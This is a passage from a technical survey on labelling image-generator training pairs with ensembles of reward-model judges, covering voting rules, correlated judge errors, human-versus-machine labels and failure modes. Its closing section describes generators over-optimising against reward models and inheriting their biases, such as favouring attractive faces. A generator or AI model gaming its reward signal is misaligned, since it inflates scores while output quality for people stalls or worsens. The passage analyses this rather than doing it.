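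A majority vote implicitly gives more weight to qualities that more judges measure. In the example pair, four judges respond strongly to looks and one checks the content, so the better-looking image wins whenever looks and content conflict. Replacing two of the four with judges similar to VQAScore would reverse the label. A judge that barely prefers A also counts as much as one that strongly prefers B.

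The share of votes can serve as a soft label, so four votes out of five give 0.8. Using this label is the same as averaging the Diffusion-DPO losses for the five judges' individual verdicts. Tamboli and colleagues argue against averaging losses because opposing verdicts push the generator in opposite directions, which can slow training. But those opposing pushes also preserve the judges' doubt. After a 3–2 vote, for example, the generator can settle at a probability of 0.6 that the majority's choice is better.

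Unanimity, the strictest voting rule, labels a pair only if every judge picks the same image, so it discards a lot of data. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) required the human label and four model judges to agree on each pair from Pick-a-Pic v2, and lost 82% of the pairs.

### Worst-case scores

A cautious developer may want an image to score well with every judge. The worst-case rule compares the two images' lowest normalised scores and prefers the image with the higher one. This makes it harder for an image to win when most judges score it highly but one scores it very low, as with image A in the example.

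The rule's weakness is that a single poor judge can determine the label. If one judge does no better than chance on the kind of image in question, its low scores will override the other judges' scores on many pairs.

*Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) describes a softer rule, which subtracts λ times the variance of the normalised scores from their average. A larger λ penalises an image more when the judges disagree about it. The table above uses λ = 1, and B wins that pair for any λ above about 0.6. The paper also notes that a plain average can be effective, particularly when the judges are similar in quality.

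### How Syn-Pic ranks four images

Karthik and colleagues had four images for each prompt in Syn-Pic, so they needed a ranking. They pooled several reward models because some respond more to visual quality and others to the match with the prompt. The procedure for one prompt is:

1. Four generators make one image each: Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, PixArt-Σ and Stable Cascade.
2. Five reward models score all four images: HPSv2.1 (an update of HPSv2), MPS, PickScore, VQAScore and ImageReward.
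3. Within each reward model's scores, every image meets the other three and earns a win each time its score is higher. An exact tie earns neither image a win.
4. The final score of an image is its number of wins divided by 15, since it meets three rivals under each of five reward models.

Suppose the reward models rank images A, B, C and D as follows.

| Reward model | Ranking | Wins for A | B | C | D |
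|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | A, B, C, D | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| MPS | A, B, C, D | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| PickScore | A, B, C, D | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| ImageReward | B, A, C, D | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| VQAScore | C, D, A, B | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Total wins | | 12 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Total divided by 15 | | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.13 |

Rounded to one decimal, A scores 0.8, B 0.6, C 0.5 and D 0.1, which gives six ordered pairs. All five models prefer C to D, and the vote on each of the other five pairs is 4–1. The gaps between the scores do not show how many models agreed. B leads C by 0.13 and A leads D by 0.67, but both votes are 4–1.

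The same four scores can come from very different votes. Suppose three reward models rank the images B, A, C, D and the other two rank them A, C, D, B. Images A, B, C and D again score 12, 9, 7 and 2, so A finishes first, although three of the five models prefer B to A. Syn-Pic's score is in effect a Borda count, a voting method known to allow this. A developer who wants the majority verdict on each pair needs to store the votes as well as the final scores.

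An image's score also depends on the images it is compared with. If a weaker generator replaced one of the other three, the score would tend to rise even though the image had not changed. Because each image comes from a different generator, a label also partly reflects which generator tends to do better. The labels are probably more accurate than they would be for images from a single generator, since images from different generators are easier to compare.

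### Win rates and the Pareto frontier

Syn-Pic discards the size of each lead. Lee and colleagues keep some of it in their method, Calibrated Preference Optimization (CaPO). The generator makes 16 images for a prompt, and CaPO estimates how often each would beat the other 15 according to one judge:

win rate of image i = average over all other images j of sigmoid( r_i − r_j )

Three images with rewards of 3, 1 and 0 would have win rates of 0.92, 0.43 and 0.16. If the best image had a reward of 10 instead of 3, its win rate would rise only to 1.00, so one extreme score can't dominate a sum over judges. Replacing the sigmoid with a count of wins and then averaging over the judges would give Syn-Pic's score.

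The formula assumes that a one-point lead means the same thing for every judge. Raw VQAScores differ by at most 1, which would keep all of VQAScore's win rates between 0.27 and 0.73 and give it little influence. Lee and colleagues therefore adjust VQAScore and VILA before applying the formula. "Calibrated" here means that the judges' scores share a unit. The formula does not compare the win rates with human choices, so it does not correct a judge that is confidently wrong.

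With several judges, each image has several win rates. One image dominates another if every judge gives it at least as high a win rate. The images that no other image dominates form the upper Pareto frontier, and the images that dominate no other image form the lower one. CaPO draws the winner of each pair from the upper frontier and the loser from the lower. Here is a small example with four images and two judges:

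| Image | Win rate from judge 1 | Win rate from judge 2 | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.4 | Upper |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.9 | Upper |
| R | 0.2 | 0.5 | Lower |
| S | 0.4 | 0.2 | Lower |

CaPO can pair P with R even though judge 2 ranks R higher, so choosing pairs from the two frontiers doesn't guarantee that the judges agree. The label is the difference between the two images' average win rates, here 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. A squared-error loss moves the generator's margin towards this number, so the target margin is small for a nearly even pair.

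Lee and colleagues compared frontier pairs with a simpler rule that adds the win rates and pairs the images with the highest and lowest totals. For Stable Diffusion XL, VILA scored the fine-tuned generator's image higher than the original's on 79.2% of prompts with frontier pairs and 75.0% with summed win rates. With MPS, the figure was 61.2% for both. These judges had also made the labels, so the comparison shows how well each rule raises their scores, and people might not see the same difference.

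### One verdict per quality

All the rules above combine the judges' scores into one label per pair. If the winning image looks better but matches the prompt less well, Diffusion-DPO trains the generator towards both the better looks and the worse match. Jang and colleagues' Multi-reward Conditional DPO (MCDPO) keeps the judges' labels separate.

Each pair of images gets a win, a loss or a tie from each of five sources: the original human label, the LAION aesthetic predictor, CLIP, HPSv2 and PickScore. Each model's scores are normalised and sorted into 100 bins, and two images in the same bin tie. The generator receives the five outcomes as an extra input alongside the prompt, in words such as "win tie".

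Suppose image A wins on looks and image B wins on content. The loss favours A when the input is "win, lose" and B when it is "lose, win". The generator can fit both cases only by learning which qualities each word refers to. Users can later ask it for a win on all five counts.

Some qualities are easier to learn than others and can dominate training, so Jang and colleagues randomly replace some of the outcomes with ties. Without this step, the LAION predictor scored the fine-tuned generator higher on 96.0% of prompts, but CLIP did so on only 49.2%. Adding the step changed these figures to 91.8% and 57.6%.

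Jang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 18% of Pick-a-Pic v2, about 180,000 pairs, and Stable Diffusion XL on 3%, about 30,000 pairs. Human raters then ranked the output of five versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 100 prompts. The MCDPO version averaged a rank of 2.14 (1 is best), against 3.28 for a Diffusion-DPO version trained on the full dataset. When trained only on conflicting pairs, MCDPO had a win rate of 77.0% against the original generator, averaged over six automatic judges, and Diffusion-DPO had 59.0%. Pairs that a unanimity rule would discard can therefore still be useful.

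The drawback is that MCDPO needs extra layers in the generator and an additional training stage, whereas Diffusion-DPO can use labels from the other voting rules unchanged. MCDPO can treat a missing outcome as a tie, so a developer could mix pairs that have a human label with pairs that don't. But every pair in these experiments had a human label, so the results don't show how well the method works when most of those labels are missing.

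### When does agreement mean that a label is correct?

Suppose that each of five judges picks the image people prefer on 70% of pairs, and that their errors are independent. The probability that at least three of them are right is

0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.837

All five judges agree on 17% of pairs, and those unanimous labels are right 98.6% of the time. An ensemble is useful because it combines five mediocre judges into a good one, and because their agreement shows which labels are most trustworthy.

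Now suppose that all five judges give the same verdict on half of the pairs, perhaps because they learned from the same data, and that this shared verdict is right 70% of the time. On the other half, their errors are still independent. The ensemble is now less accurate than before, even though each judge's accuracy is unchanged.

| | Independent errors | Shared verdict on half the pairs |
|---|---|---|
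| One judge is right | 70% | 70% |
| The majority is right | 83.7% | 76.8% |
| All five judges agree | 17% of pairs | 58.5% of pairs |
| A unanimous label is right | 98.6% | 74.2% |
| A 4–1 label is right | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| A 3–2 label is right | 70.0% | 70.0% |

Unanimous labels from the ensemble with shared verdicts are hardly more accurate than a single judge's. Its judges agree more than three times as often as the other ensemble's, so someone who saw only the votes would think it was the better ensemble. Its unanimous labels are also less reliable than its 4–1 labels, because a 4–1 split can occur only when the judges are not all repeating a shared verdict. This last result depends on the example treating shared errors as all-or-nothing.

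The table also shows that the majority's vote share differs from its probability of being right. A 4–1 vote should get a soft label of 0.93 instead of 0.8 if the judges' errors are independent, and a unanimous vote should get 0.74 instead of 1 if their verdicts are shared.

### How strongly judges' errors are correlated

The most direct measurements come from language models that judge text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven model families and converted the correlation of their errors into a number of independent votes:

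effective votes = k / ( 1 + (k − 1) φ )

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. In the example with shared verdicts, φ is 0.5, so the five judges are worth 1.7 independent votes. On a test where the models chose the better of two answers, Kohli measured a φ of 0.44, which makes nine judges worth 2.0 independent votes. The majority vote of those nine was right on 92.7% of items, while the best single judge was right on 95.5%.

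On another task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, φ was 0.39. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on more than 99.9% of the items they all agreed on. When at least one model dissented, the majority was right on 63.1% of items, so unanimity was a useful sign that a label was correct, unlike in the invented example.

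Adding judges helps very little once their errors are correlated. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, which is 2.6 votes if φ is 0.39. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 language models were worth only 2.0 to 2.2 votes on three tasks of this kind. The models' combined vote shares matched those of 100 people per item about as closely as the shares from two to four randomly chosen people would. Vote shares used as soft labels may therefore be a poor measure of how divided people are, even when the panel is large.

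Judges from different companies are not necessarily independent either. In Kohli's panel, errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Errors coincided more between more accurate models. A choice between two images has only one wrong answer, so the relevant measure for image preferences is how often judges misjudge the same pairs. Using another type of judge may not make the errors independent, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between general language models and specialised decision models.

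For image judges, the correlations that Jang and colleagues computed on Pick-a-Pic v2 allow a rough estimate. PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP correlate with one another at 0.42 to 0.47, but with the human choice at only 0.26, 0.10 and 0.13. If these figures describe wins and losses on pairs, the correlation between the errors of judges j and k is

( ρ_jk − ρ_jh ρ_kh ) / √( (1 − ρ_jh²)(1 − ρ_kh²) )

where ρ_jk is the correlation between the two judges and ρ_jh and ρ_kh are their correlations with the human choice. The result lies between 0.40 and 0.46 for each two of the three judges, close to the values for language models. The three are then worth about 1.6 independent votes.

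This estimate may be too high. Jang and colleagues do not specify whether they correlated score differences within pairs or scores of single images, and single-image scores can correlate just because some prompts are easier. A user's unusual choice also makes all good judges wrong at once, even when their scores are reasonable.

The LAION predictor's correlation with the human choice is 0.01, so on these pairs its vote is little better than a coin toss. It would therefore make a poor fourth judge, even though it is almost uncorrelated with PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP. A useful addition must be right more often than chance and make its errors on different pairs from the other judges. Li and colleagues found such judges among language models. In panels of five and seven, they replaced one or two of the most accurate members, whose errors overlapped, with less accurate ones. The panels' judgements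 became more diverse, and their accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

### Estimating accuracy without human labels

Not all judges deserve an equal vote. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each judge's accuracy from the votes alone. It also estimates how common each true label is. As *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) explains, it assumes that judges' votes are independent once one knows the true label. Applied to image pairs, a simple version works like this:

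1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at every label.
2. Estimate each judge's accuracy from how often it agrees with the current labels.
3. Recompute the probability of every label, giving more weight to judges with a higher estimated accuracy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

It may seem surprising that votes alone can reveal who is right. The reason is that accurate judges agree with one another more often than inaccurate ones do. Two independent judges with accuracies a and b agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), which one can rewrite as

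2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 62% of pairs, judges 1 and 3 on 56%, and judges 2 and 3 on 54%. The left-hand side, which is twice the agreement rate minus 1, is then 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08. Multiplying the two values that involve judge 1 and dividing by the third gives 0.36, whose square root is 0.6, so judge 1 is right 80% of the time. The same steps give 70% for judge 2 and 60% for judge 3. (The negative root would also fit, so we have to assume that most judges beat chance.) The best weight for a judge with accuracy a is log(a / (1 − a)), which gives 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41. Judge 1's weight is larger than the other two combined, so its choice should become the label even when both disagree with it.

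The method overestimates accuracy when judges share errors, because shared errors also produce agreement. In the example with a shared verdict on half the pairs, any two judges agree 79% of the time. From that rate, the same arithmetic estimates each judge's accuracy at 88%, when it is really 70%. It also gives unanimous labels a more than 99.99% probability of being right, when only 74.2% of them are.

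The method can even underrate the best judges. Suppose three judges always give the same verdict and are right on 60% of pairs, while two others err independently and are right on 80%. The three identical judges always form the majority, so their verdicts become the first guess. Step 2 then rates them as 100% accurate and the two better judges as 56% accurate, and further rounds change nothing. VQAScore could be underrated in this way in a panel like Syn-Pic's if it correctly detected missing objects that the other four reward models did not.

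In Kohli's tests on language models, Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than a simple majority vote on one dataset (70.7% against 72.0%), slightly better on another (89.5% against 88.7%) and about the same on the other two. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy, which requires correct answers for some items, gained at most 0.2 points.

Other methods try to model the dependence between judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), for example, includes terms for judges that tend to vote together. This can stop three near-copies from counting as three separate votes, but it cannot show whether judges agree because they are right or because they share a bias, unless one adds assumptions about that bias. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also finds that averaging reduces errors that differ between judges, but that disagreement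 cannot reveal an error they all make.

If every judge in a panel prefers glossy pictures, their votes alone cannot show whether people prefer them too. Human labels on some of the pairs can reveal such a shared bias, as long as the sample includes pairs on which the judges are unanimous. These labels also make it possible to correct the judges instead of dropping the weaker ones. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that, for language-model judges, correction is usually the better use of a limited number of labels.

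## Do image generators improve when an ensemble supplies the labels?

Fine-tuning on an ensemble's labels improves image generators, according to both automatic tests and human raters. There is much less evidence that several judges produce better labels than one good judge, or that machine labels are as good as human labels for the same images. Few studies change only the labels and keep everything else fixed.

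### The labelling experiment on Stable Diffusion XL

Karthik and colleagues presented the most direct test at ICCV 2025, a computer vision conference. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) with Diffusion-DPO several times, using a different source of labels each time. Each version then made images for DPG-Bench, a set of detailed prompts that average 67 words.

They used two measures of how well an image follows its prompt. For the DSG score, software breaks the prompt into questions, a model answers them about the image, and the score is the percentage it gets right. The other is VQAScore, which is also one of the five judges that labelled Syn-Pic. They measured visual quality with Q-Align, a VLM fine-tuned to rate how attractive an image is from 0 to 1.

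| Source of labels | DSG score | VQAScore | Q-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74.65 | 84.33 | 0.72 |
| Random choice | 75.66 | 84.42 | 0.74 |
| People (Pick-a-Pic v2) | 76.74 | 85.67 | 0.74 |
| HPSv2.1 alone | 78.04 | 86.22 | 0.83 |
| Five reward models | 78.84 | 86.27 | 0.81 |

The five reward models' labels raised the DSG score by 4.2 points, twice as much as the human labels did. The table is not firm evidence that machine labels are better than human ones, or that using five reward models is better than using one.

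### Better labels or better images?

Humans labelled the Pick-a-Pic v2 images, while reward models labelled the Syn-Pic images, which are larger and come from newer generators. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of label quality from that of image quality, and Karthik and colleagues take it as a sign that image quality matters.

In another experiment, they trained SDXL only to reproduce the winning Syn-Pic images, without showing it any losing ones. This gave a DSG score of 76.56, almost the same as Diffusion-DPO with human labels, and a higher Q-Align score of 0.78. The reward models had still picked the winners, but training on good images alone evidently produces much of the improvement.

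In the other, they rebuilt the dataset using only SDXL images, generated with different random seeds. They trained on it with RankDPO, their variant of the Diffusion-DPO loss that gives more weight to pairs far apart in the ranking.

| Images used with RankDPO | DSG score | VQAScore | Q-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| From four generators | 79.26 | 87.52 | 0.81 |
| From SDXL only | 78.40 | 86.76 | 0.74 |

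Without the other generators' images, SDXL kept most of its gain in prompt following but lost nearly all of its gain in visual quality. Its Q-Align score of 0.74 was no better than its score with human labels or random ones. The visual advantage of the machine-labelled data over Pick-a-Pic may therefore come largely from the images rather than the labels. It is harder to attribute the advantage in prompt following to the images, although SDXL's own images also differ from most of those in Pick-a-Pic.

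The random labels raised the DSG score by one point, even though they contain no information about which image is better. In theory they should do almost nothing. Before training, the generator favours neither image of a pair, so a label pushes it equally hard towards whichever image it names. Over many random labels, these pushes should roughly cancel. The gain could be due to chance, either in the training run or in the test images, and Karthik and colleagues give no margins of error that would settle this.

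### Five judges compared with one

Labelling with all five judges instead of HPSv2.1 alone raised the DSG score by 0.8 points, less than the random labels added. VQAScore rose by only 0.05, and Q-Align fell from 0.83 to 0.81. This is weak evidence for using all five judges, because there is only one result per set of labels and no margins of error.

If the differences are real, the panel seems to have changed the balance between qualities instead of improving all of them. HPSv2.1 labels made the pictures slightly more attractive, and adding judges such as VQAScore made them follow the prompt slightly better. A developer may still want the panel, since reward models take little compute to run.

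### When a judge supplies both the labels and the test scores

VQAScore helped label the training data and was also a measure of success. This overlap is common, and it can make training look more successful than it was. For example, if a reward model scores saturated images too highly, it will tend to label them as winners, and the generator will learn to make them. If the same model then scores the new images, the extra saturation will raise their scores even if people see no improvement.

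In the SDXL experiment, the overlap probably did little harm, because training on HPSv2.1's labels, which were made without VQAScore, led to almost the same VQAScore as training on the panel's labels.

The ensemble matters more in other studies. Lee and colleagues trained SDXL with CaPO, described in the previous section, using three judges separately and then together. SDXL generated the training images in every case. The table shows how often each judge scored the fine-tuned generator's image above the original generator's, where 50% means no change.

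| Judges that made the labels | Measured by MPS | Measured by VQAScore | Measured by VILA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPS | 61.1 | 49.7 | 64.9 |
| VQAScore | 55.5 | 53.2 | 58.7 |
| VILA | 54.1 | 49.6 | 83.1 |
| All three | 61.2 | 54.6 | 79.2 |

VILA's scores alone would overstate the benefit of training on its labels. The new images won 83.1% of the time by VILA's scores but showed no improvement by VQAScore. With plain Diffusion-DPO and VILA's labels, they won only 46.4% of the time by VQAScore, so they matched their prompts less well than before.

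On each measure, the generator trained on the combined labels scored nearly as high as the one trained on the best single judge's labels, or slightly higher. This is an argument for an ensemble, because a developer gets one generator that scores well on all three measures. But the same three judges supplied the labels and the scores, so the last row doesn't show whether people or other judges would prefer the images.

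*Drifting Preference Optimization for One-Step Generative Models* (2026) shows the same pattern in SD-Turbo, a fast generator, though with new images labelled during training instead of a fixed dataset. Training on ImageReward raised the ImageReward score from 5.75 to 16.25 but lowered the CLIP score from 26.5 to 24.0 and HPSv2 from 35.8 to 32.6. Training on CLIP and PickScore together raised all five scores in the study, including the three not used in training. Adding an aesthetic predictor as a third reward model then lowered HPSv2 to 35.1, slightly below its starting point. A larger ensemble is therefore not always better, and detecting this requires a score from outside the ensemble.

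Training with one reward model can also improve scores from others. *RewardSDS* (2025), which uses reward models in a different training method, found that each reward model worked best when it also measured the results, but that the other reward models' scores improved too. The team still asked 50 people to rate the images for realism and match to the prompt, because either might have worsened even as the scores rose.

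### Tests that don't rely on the same judges

A fairer automatic test scores the images with a model that supplied none of the labels and, preferably, wasn't trained on the same data as the models that did. Using PickScore to label and HPSv2 to test, or the reverse, is a poor choice because both were fine-tuned from the same version of CLIP. Even the DSG score is only partly independent of VQAScore, since both depend on a model's answers to questions about the image.

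GenEval's 553 short prompts specify objects, numbers, colours and positions, and an object detector checks whether the image contains them. An image's glossiness therefore does not affect its score. But GenEval uses CLIP to identify colours, so it still overlaps somewhat with CLIP-based judges.

Both teams' generators improved on GenEval. RankDPO raised SDXL's score from 0.55 to 0.61, and Lee and colleagues, using labels from three judges, raised it from 0.55 to 0.59. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a newer generator, RankDPO raised the score from 0.70 to 0.74, and Lee and colleagues raised it from 0.68 to 0.71. The teams' starting scores for that generator differ by 0.02, half the larger gain, so small differences between the papers mean little.

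The improvement is uneven. RankDPO raised SDXL's score for showing two objects from 0.74 to 0.86, but the score for placing objects correctly went from 0.15 to 0.14. In Lee and colleagues' test, the position score stayed at 0.15. These results fit the finding that most older reward models can barely tell whether objects are in the right place. On the benchmark T2I-CompBench, however, RankDPO raised SDXL's spatial score from 21.3 to 24.5.

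GenEval is not an independent test if developers train on it. *Aligning One-Step Generative Models with Reward-Weighted Transport Distillation* (2026) uses an adapted GenEval score as a training reward, with a bonus for every image that passes the original check. The team removed prompts that overlapped with the test, but the same detector still produced both the reward and the final score.

Blind human comparison is the most relevant test, since the aim is to make images that people prefer. Karthik and colleagues showed users pairs of images for 450 DPG-Bench prompts and asked which was better overall, considering both looks and match to the prompt. Users chose images from the RankDPO version of SDXL more often than those from the original or from a Diffusion-DPO version trained on Pick-a-Pic v2, so people saw an improvement, as the automatic judges had. But the RankDPO version combined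 five judges, newer images and a different loss, and users did not compare it with a version trained on one judge's labels, so their preferences can't show which of these changes helped.

### Nine judges on the same generator's images

The closest thing to a controlled comparison of one judge with several comes from inpainting, where a generator fills in a masked part of a picture. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which extends *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), tested two generators, BrushNet and the newer FLUX.1 Fill. Each generator made 16 candidates for every prompt and masked picture, and nine judges scored them. For each judge, the team made the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates into a preference pair, then fine-tuned the generator on those pairs with the same settings every time.

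They also made an ensemble by averaging each candidate's rank across the judges. When there are no ties, this gives the same order as Syn-Pic's count of wins. As a control, they trained on pairs picked at random.

GPT-4, which had made none of the labels, then scored the results from 0 to 100 for looks, structure and match to the prompt. The table gives its scores on two sets of test pictures, BrushBench and EditBench, for some of the judges.

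| Source of labels | BrushNet, BrushBench | BrushNet, EditBench | FLUX.1 Fill, BrushBench | FLUX.1 Fill, EditBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 79.4 | 57.0 | 83.9 | 67.0 |
| Random choice | 79.2 | 56.8 | 83.5 | 66.9 |
| VQAScore | 78.9 | 57.0 | 83.9 | 66.8 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 59.6 | 84.2 | 67.1 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 57.7 | 84.7 | 68.2 |
| HPSv3 | 80.6 | 57.5 | 84.6 | 68.1 |
| Ensemble | 82.2 | 59.0 | 84.6 | 67.5 |

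Random labels didn't help here, as the theory predicts. The ensemble beat the untrained generator in all four columns, ranking second in three and sixth of ten in the last. PickScore was the best single judge for BrushNet, and HPSv2 was the best for FLUX.1 Fill. A developer who chose HPSv2 for BrushNet would have gained very little on either test.

The ensemble is therefore useful mainly because it usually came close to the best judge without anyone having to know in advance which judge that was. It trails the best judge by 0.1 to 0.6 points, but this gap is too small to rank them reliably, since Yuan and colleagues report spreads of about 0.3 to 1.2 points in GPT-4's scores for these generators.

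The case for the ensemble grew stronger with more candidates and training pairs. The ensemble then gave the best results on both generators, while GPT-4's scores fell late in training when HPSv2 supplied the labels. Thirty volunteers who compared results blind also preferred the final ensemble-trained generators to earlier inpainting systems. The final version of FLUX.1 Fill scored 87.6 on BrushBench, well above the 84.6 in the table, so the rest of the training set-up matters more than the choice between the leading judges.

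The ensemble does better when the reward models score the images than when GPT-4 does. Yuan and colleagues counted 12 reward-model results for each generator, and the ensemble came first or second in 11 of them for BrushNet and 7 for FLUX.1 Fill. All of those reward models had helped to make the ensemble's labels. Using the same model to label and score didn't always raise the score, though. When VQAScore labelled the pairs for FLUX.1 Fill, the generator's VQAScore on BrushBench fell slightly.

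Inpainting leaves most of the picture unchanged, so the size of these gains may not carry over to whole images. Few other studies have tested panel size. Liu and colleagues also varied the number of judges, but they used the judges to filter human labels.

Improving one reward model may help more than adding others to the ensemble. Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2, a recent image generator, by reinforcement learning against versions of one reward model trained on about 10,000, 100,000 and 500,000 human votes. The trained generator beat the original more often when the reward model had been trained on more votes.

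### Human and machine labels compared directly

Lee and colleagues also compared machine labels with human ones, using the same Pick-a-Pic prompts for both. Two versions of SDXL were trained with Diffusion-DPO, one on the human choices in Pick-a-Pic v2 and the other on SDXL images that PickScore had labelled.

| Labels | PickScore | MPS | VQAScore | VILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 22.71 | 11.59 | 0.834 | 6.049 |
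| PickScore | 22.74 | 11.59 | 0.825 | 6.074 |

The results are about level, though the images again differ between the two rows. The experiment shows that a reward model can carry old human judgements over to new images without much loss, at least as measured by other reward models. It doesn't show that human judgements are unnecessary, because PickScore learned from the human choices in Pick-a-Pic.

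Pham and colleagues used the same image pairs to train two generators, one only on human labels and the other on a mix in which Qwen2.5-VL supplied three-quarters of the labels. In a blind comparison, raters preferred the generator trained only on human labels. Qwen2.5-VL is a single VLM, so the experiment didn't test how well an ensemble's labels would work.

In *DenseDPO*, Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) compared labels from people, VisionReward (a reward model for video) and OpenAI's o3 (a general model that can read images) for fine-tuning a video generator. Each five-second video got either one label or a label for each second. To make the seconds comparable, they generated both videos in a pair from noisy copies of the same real video. They measured the results with VisionReward.

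| Labels | Match to prompt | Visual quality | Consistency over time | Amount of motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.770 | 0.192 | 0.354 | 0.680 |
| People, whole video | 0.843 | 0.341 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| VisionReward, whole video | 0.785 | 0.347 | 0.521 | 0.622 |
| People, each second | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.632 | 0.680 |
| o3, each second | 0.842 | 0.368 | 0.598 | 0.672 |

For whole videos, human labels clearly beat machine labels on three of the four measures, even though VisionReward was measuring the effect of its own labels. For single seconds, o3's labels came close to human ones. o3 agreed with human choices on 70% of one-second clips but only 53% of whole videos, so the gap shrank when the question was easier to judge. o3 also had the advantage of quantity, as it labelled videos for all 55,000 prompts, while people had labelled 10,000 pairs second by second.

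Having more labels can make up for some random errors. When *DenseDPO* flipped 20% of the human labels at random, the prompt-match score fell from 0.863 to 0.846. Halving the number of labels lowered it to 0.806, and flipping 40% lowered it to 0.782. This favours a large set of cheap, mostly correct labels over a much smaller set of accurate ones, but only if the errors are random and don't all lean towards one style.

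### What a fixed budget buys: evidence from language models

Comparing equal numbers of human and machine labels ignores the difference in price. No image study in this literature has given both sources the same budget, but Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues did so for language models in *Human or Synthetic?* (2026). They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two tasks, giving helpful answers and writing summaries. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred answers, then trained on the preference pairs with direct preference optimization.

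A human-labelled example cost an estimated $1.30. A synthetic example, including both text and label, cost about 1 cent for helpfulness and 2 cents for summaries. For helpfulness, a $100 budget therefore bought 76 human examples or roughly 9,800 synthetic ones.

At every budget from $100 to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data on helpfulness. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars, after which more spending helped little or even hurt. Olmo 3, for example, beat the reference answers 87.6% of the time at its best but only 79.4% of the time after training on $1,000 of synthetic data. Human data improved the models more slowly but kept improving them. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models beat their best synthetic result on helpfulness, but none did on summaries.

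Splitting the $13,000 between the two sources didn't combine their advantages. For summaries, Llama 3.1 won at most 72% of comparisons with synthetic data and 59% with human data, but only 52% to 56% with mixtures. Banerjee and colleagues simply pooled the two kinds of example, and suggest that a small amount of carefully targeted human data might do better.

Human data also varied in quality. Training on preferences inferred from Reddit scores made every model less helpful than it was before training, while training on comparisons by annotators with clear guidelines led to steady improvement.

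The synthetic labels came from 32 votes per pair by one language model, Qwen3-32B, so the results don't show how much combining different judges would help. Another language model, gpt-oss-20b, picked the winning answers, and it may have some of the same preferences as the labeller. Its choices matched those of two of the researchers about as often as the two researchers' choices matched each other, but this was checked on only 50 comparisons per task.

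Human labels are also much cheaper for images. In this study, 10,000 human examples cost $13,000, but 10,000 human choices between existing images would cost $500 at five cents a comparison. If human labels were as useful for images as for text, they could start to compete with machine labels at a much smaller budget than in this study.

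## What goes wrong when a generator is trained on reward-model judgements?

A generator trained on a reward model's judgements can fail in four ways. It can inherit the reward model's preferences, such as a preference for attractive faces. It can over-optimise, so that the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality people see stalls or falls. It can lose variety and make much the same picture every time. It can also produce sexual content or skewed portrayals of people because the reward model scores such images highly.

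Most measurements of these failures come from methods that optimise a judge's score directly. Diffusion-DPO on fixed pairs exposes a judge's flaws less, so the measurements are a better guide to how training on a judge's labels would change a generator than to how large the change would be under offline training.

### Inherited taste

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, traced a preference for attractive faces from people to reward models to generators. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, though two in each set were real photographs. People tended to rank the real face they found more attractive above the other, even though both should look equally realistic. This happened even when the instructions asked about image fidelity, but the effect was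 stronger when they asked about aesthetic preference.

The team then edited 40 facial attributes one at a time and measured how each judge's score changed. Of the 40 attributes, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score for four judges: 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. The correlation for ImageReward was only 0.30, perhaps because its instructions to annotators stressed fidelity and match to the prompt over personal taste. Attractiveness was not among the top five attributes for plain CLIP, so the bias in judges built on CLIP probably comes from the preference data. In an ensemble, the four most affected judges would usually agree on the more attractive face.

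The same bias appeared in generators' output. When Mannering and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 against HPSv2.1, the generated faces became more attractive, younger and more often female during training. They also tried ReNO, a method that leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the starting noise of each image to raise its score. Using HPSv2.1 scores and the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", ReNO raised the average attractiveness of images from the generator PixArt-α from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. HPSv2.1 takes the prompt as input, but its bias towards attractive faces outweighed the word "unattractive".

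Even a mild preference can have a large effect. Rearranging the formula behind direct preference optimization gives the best generator for a reward r and a penalty of strength β:

p(x) = p_ref(x) · exp( r(x) / β ) / Z

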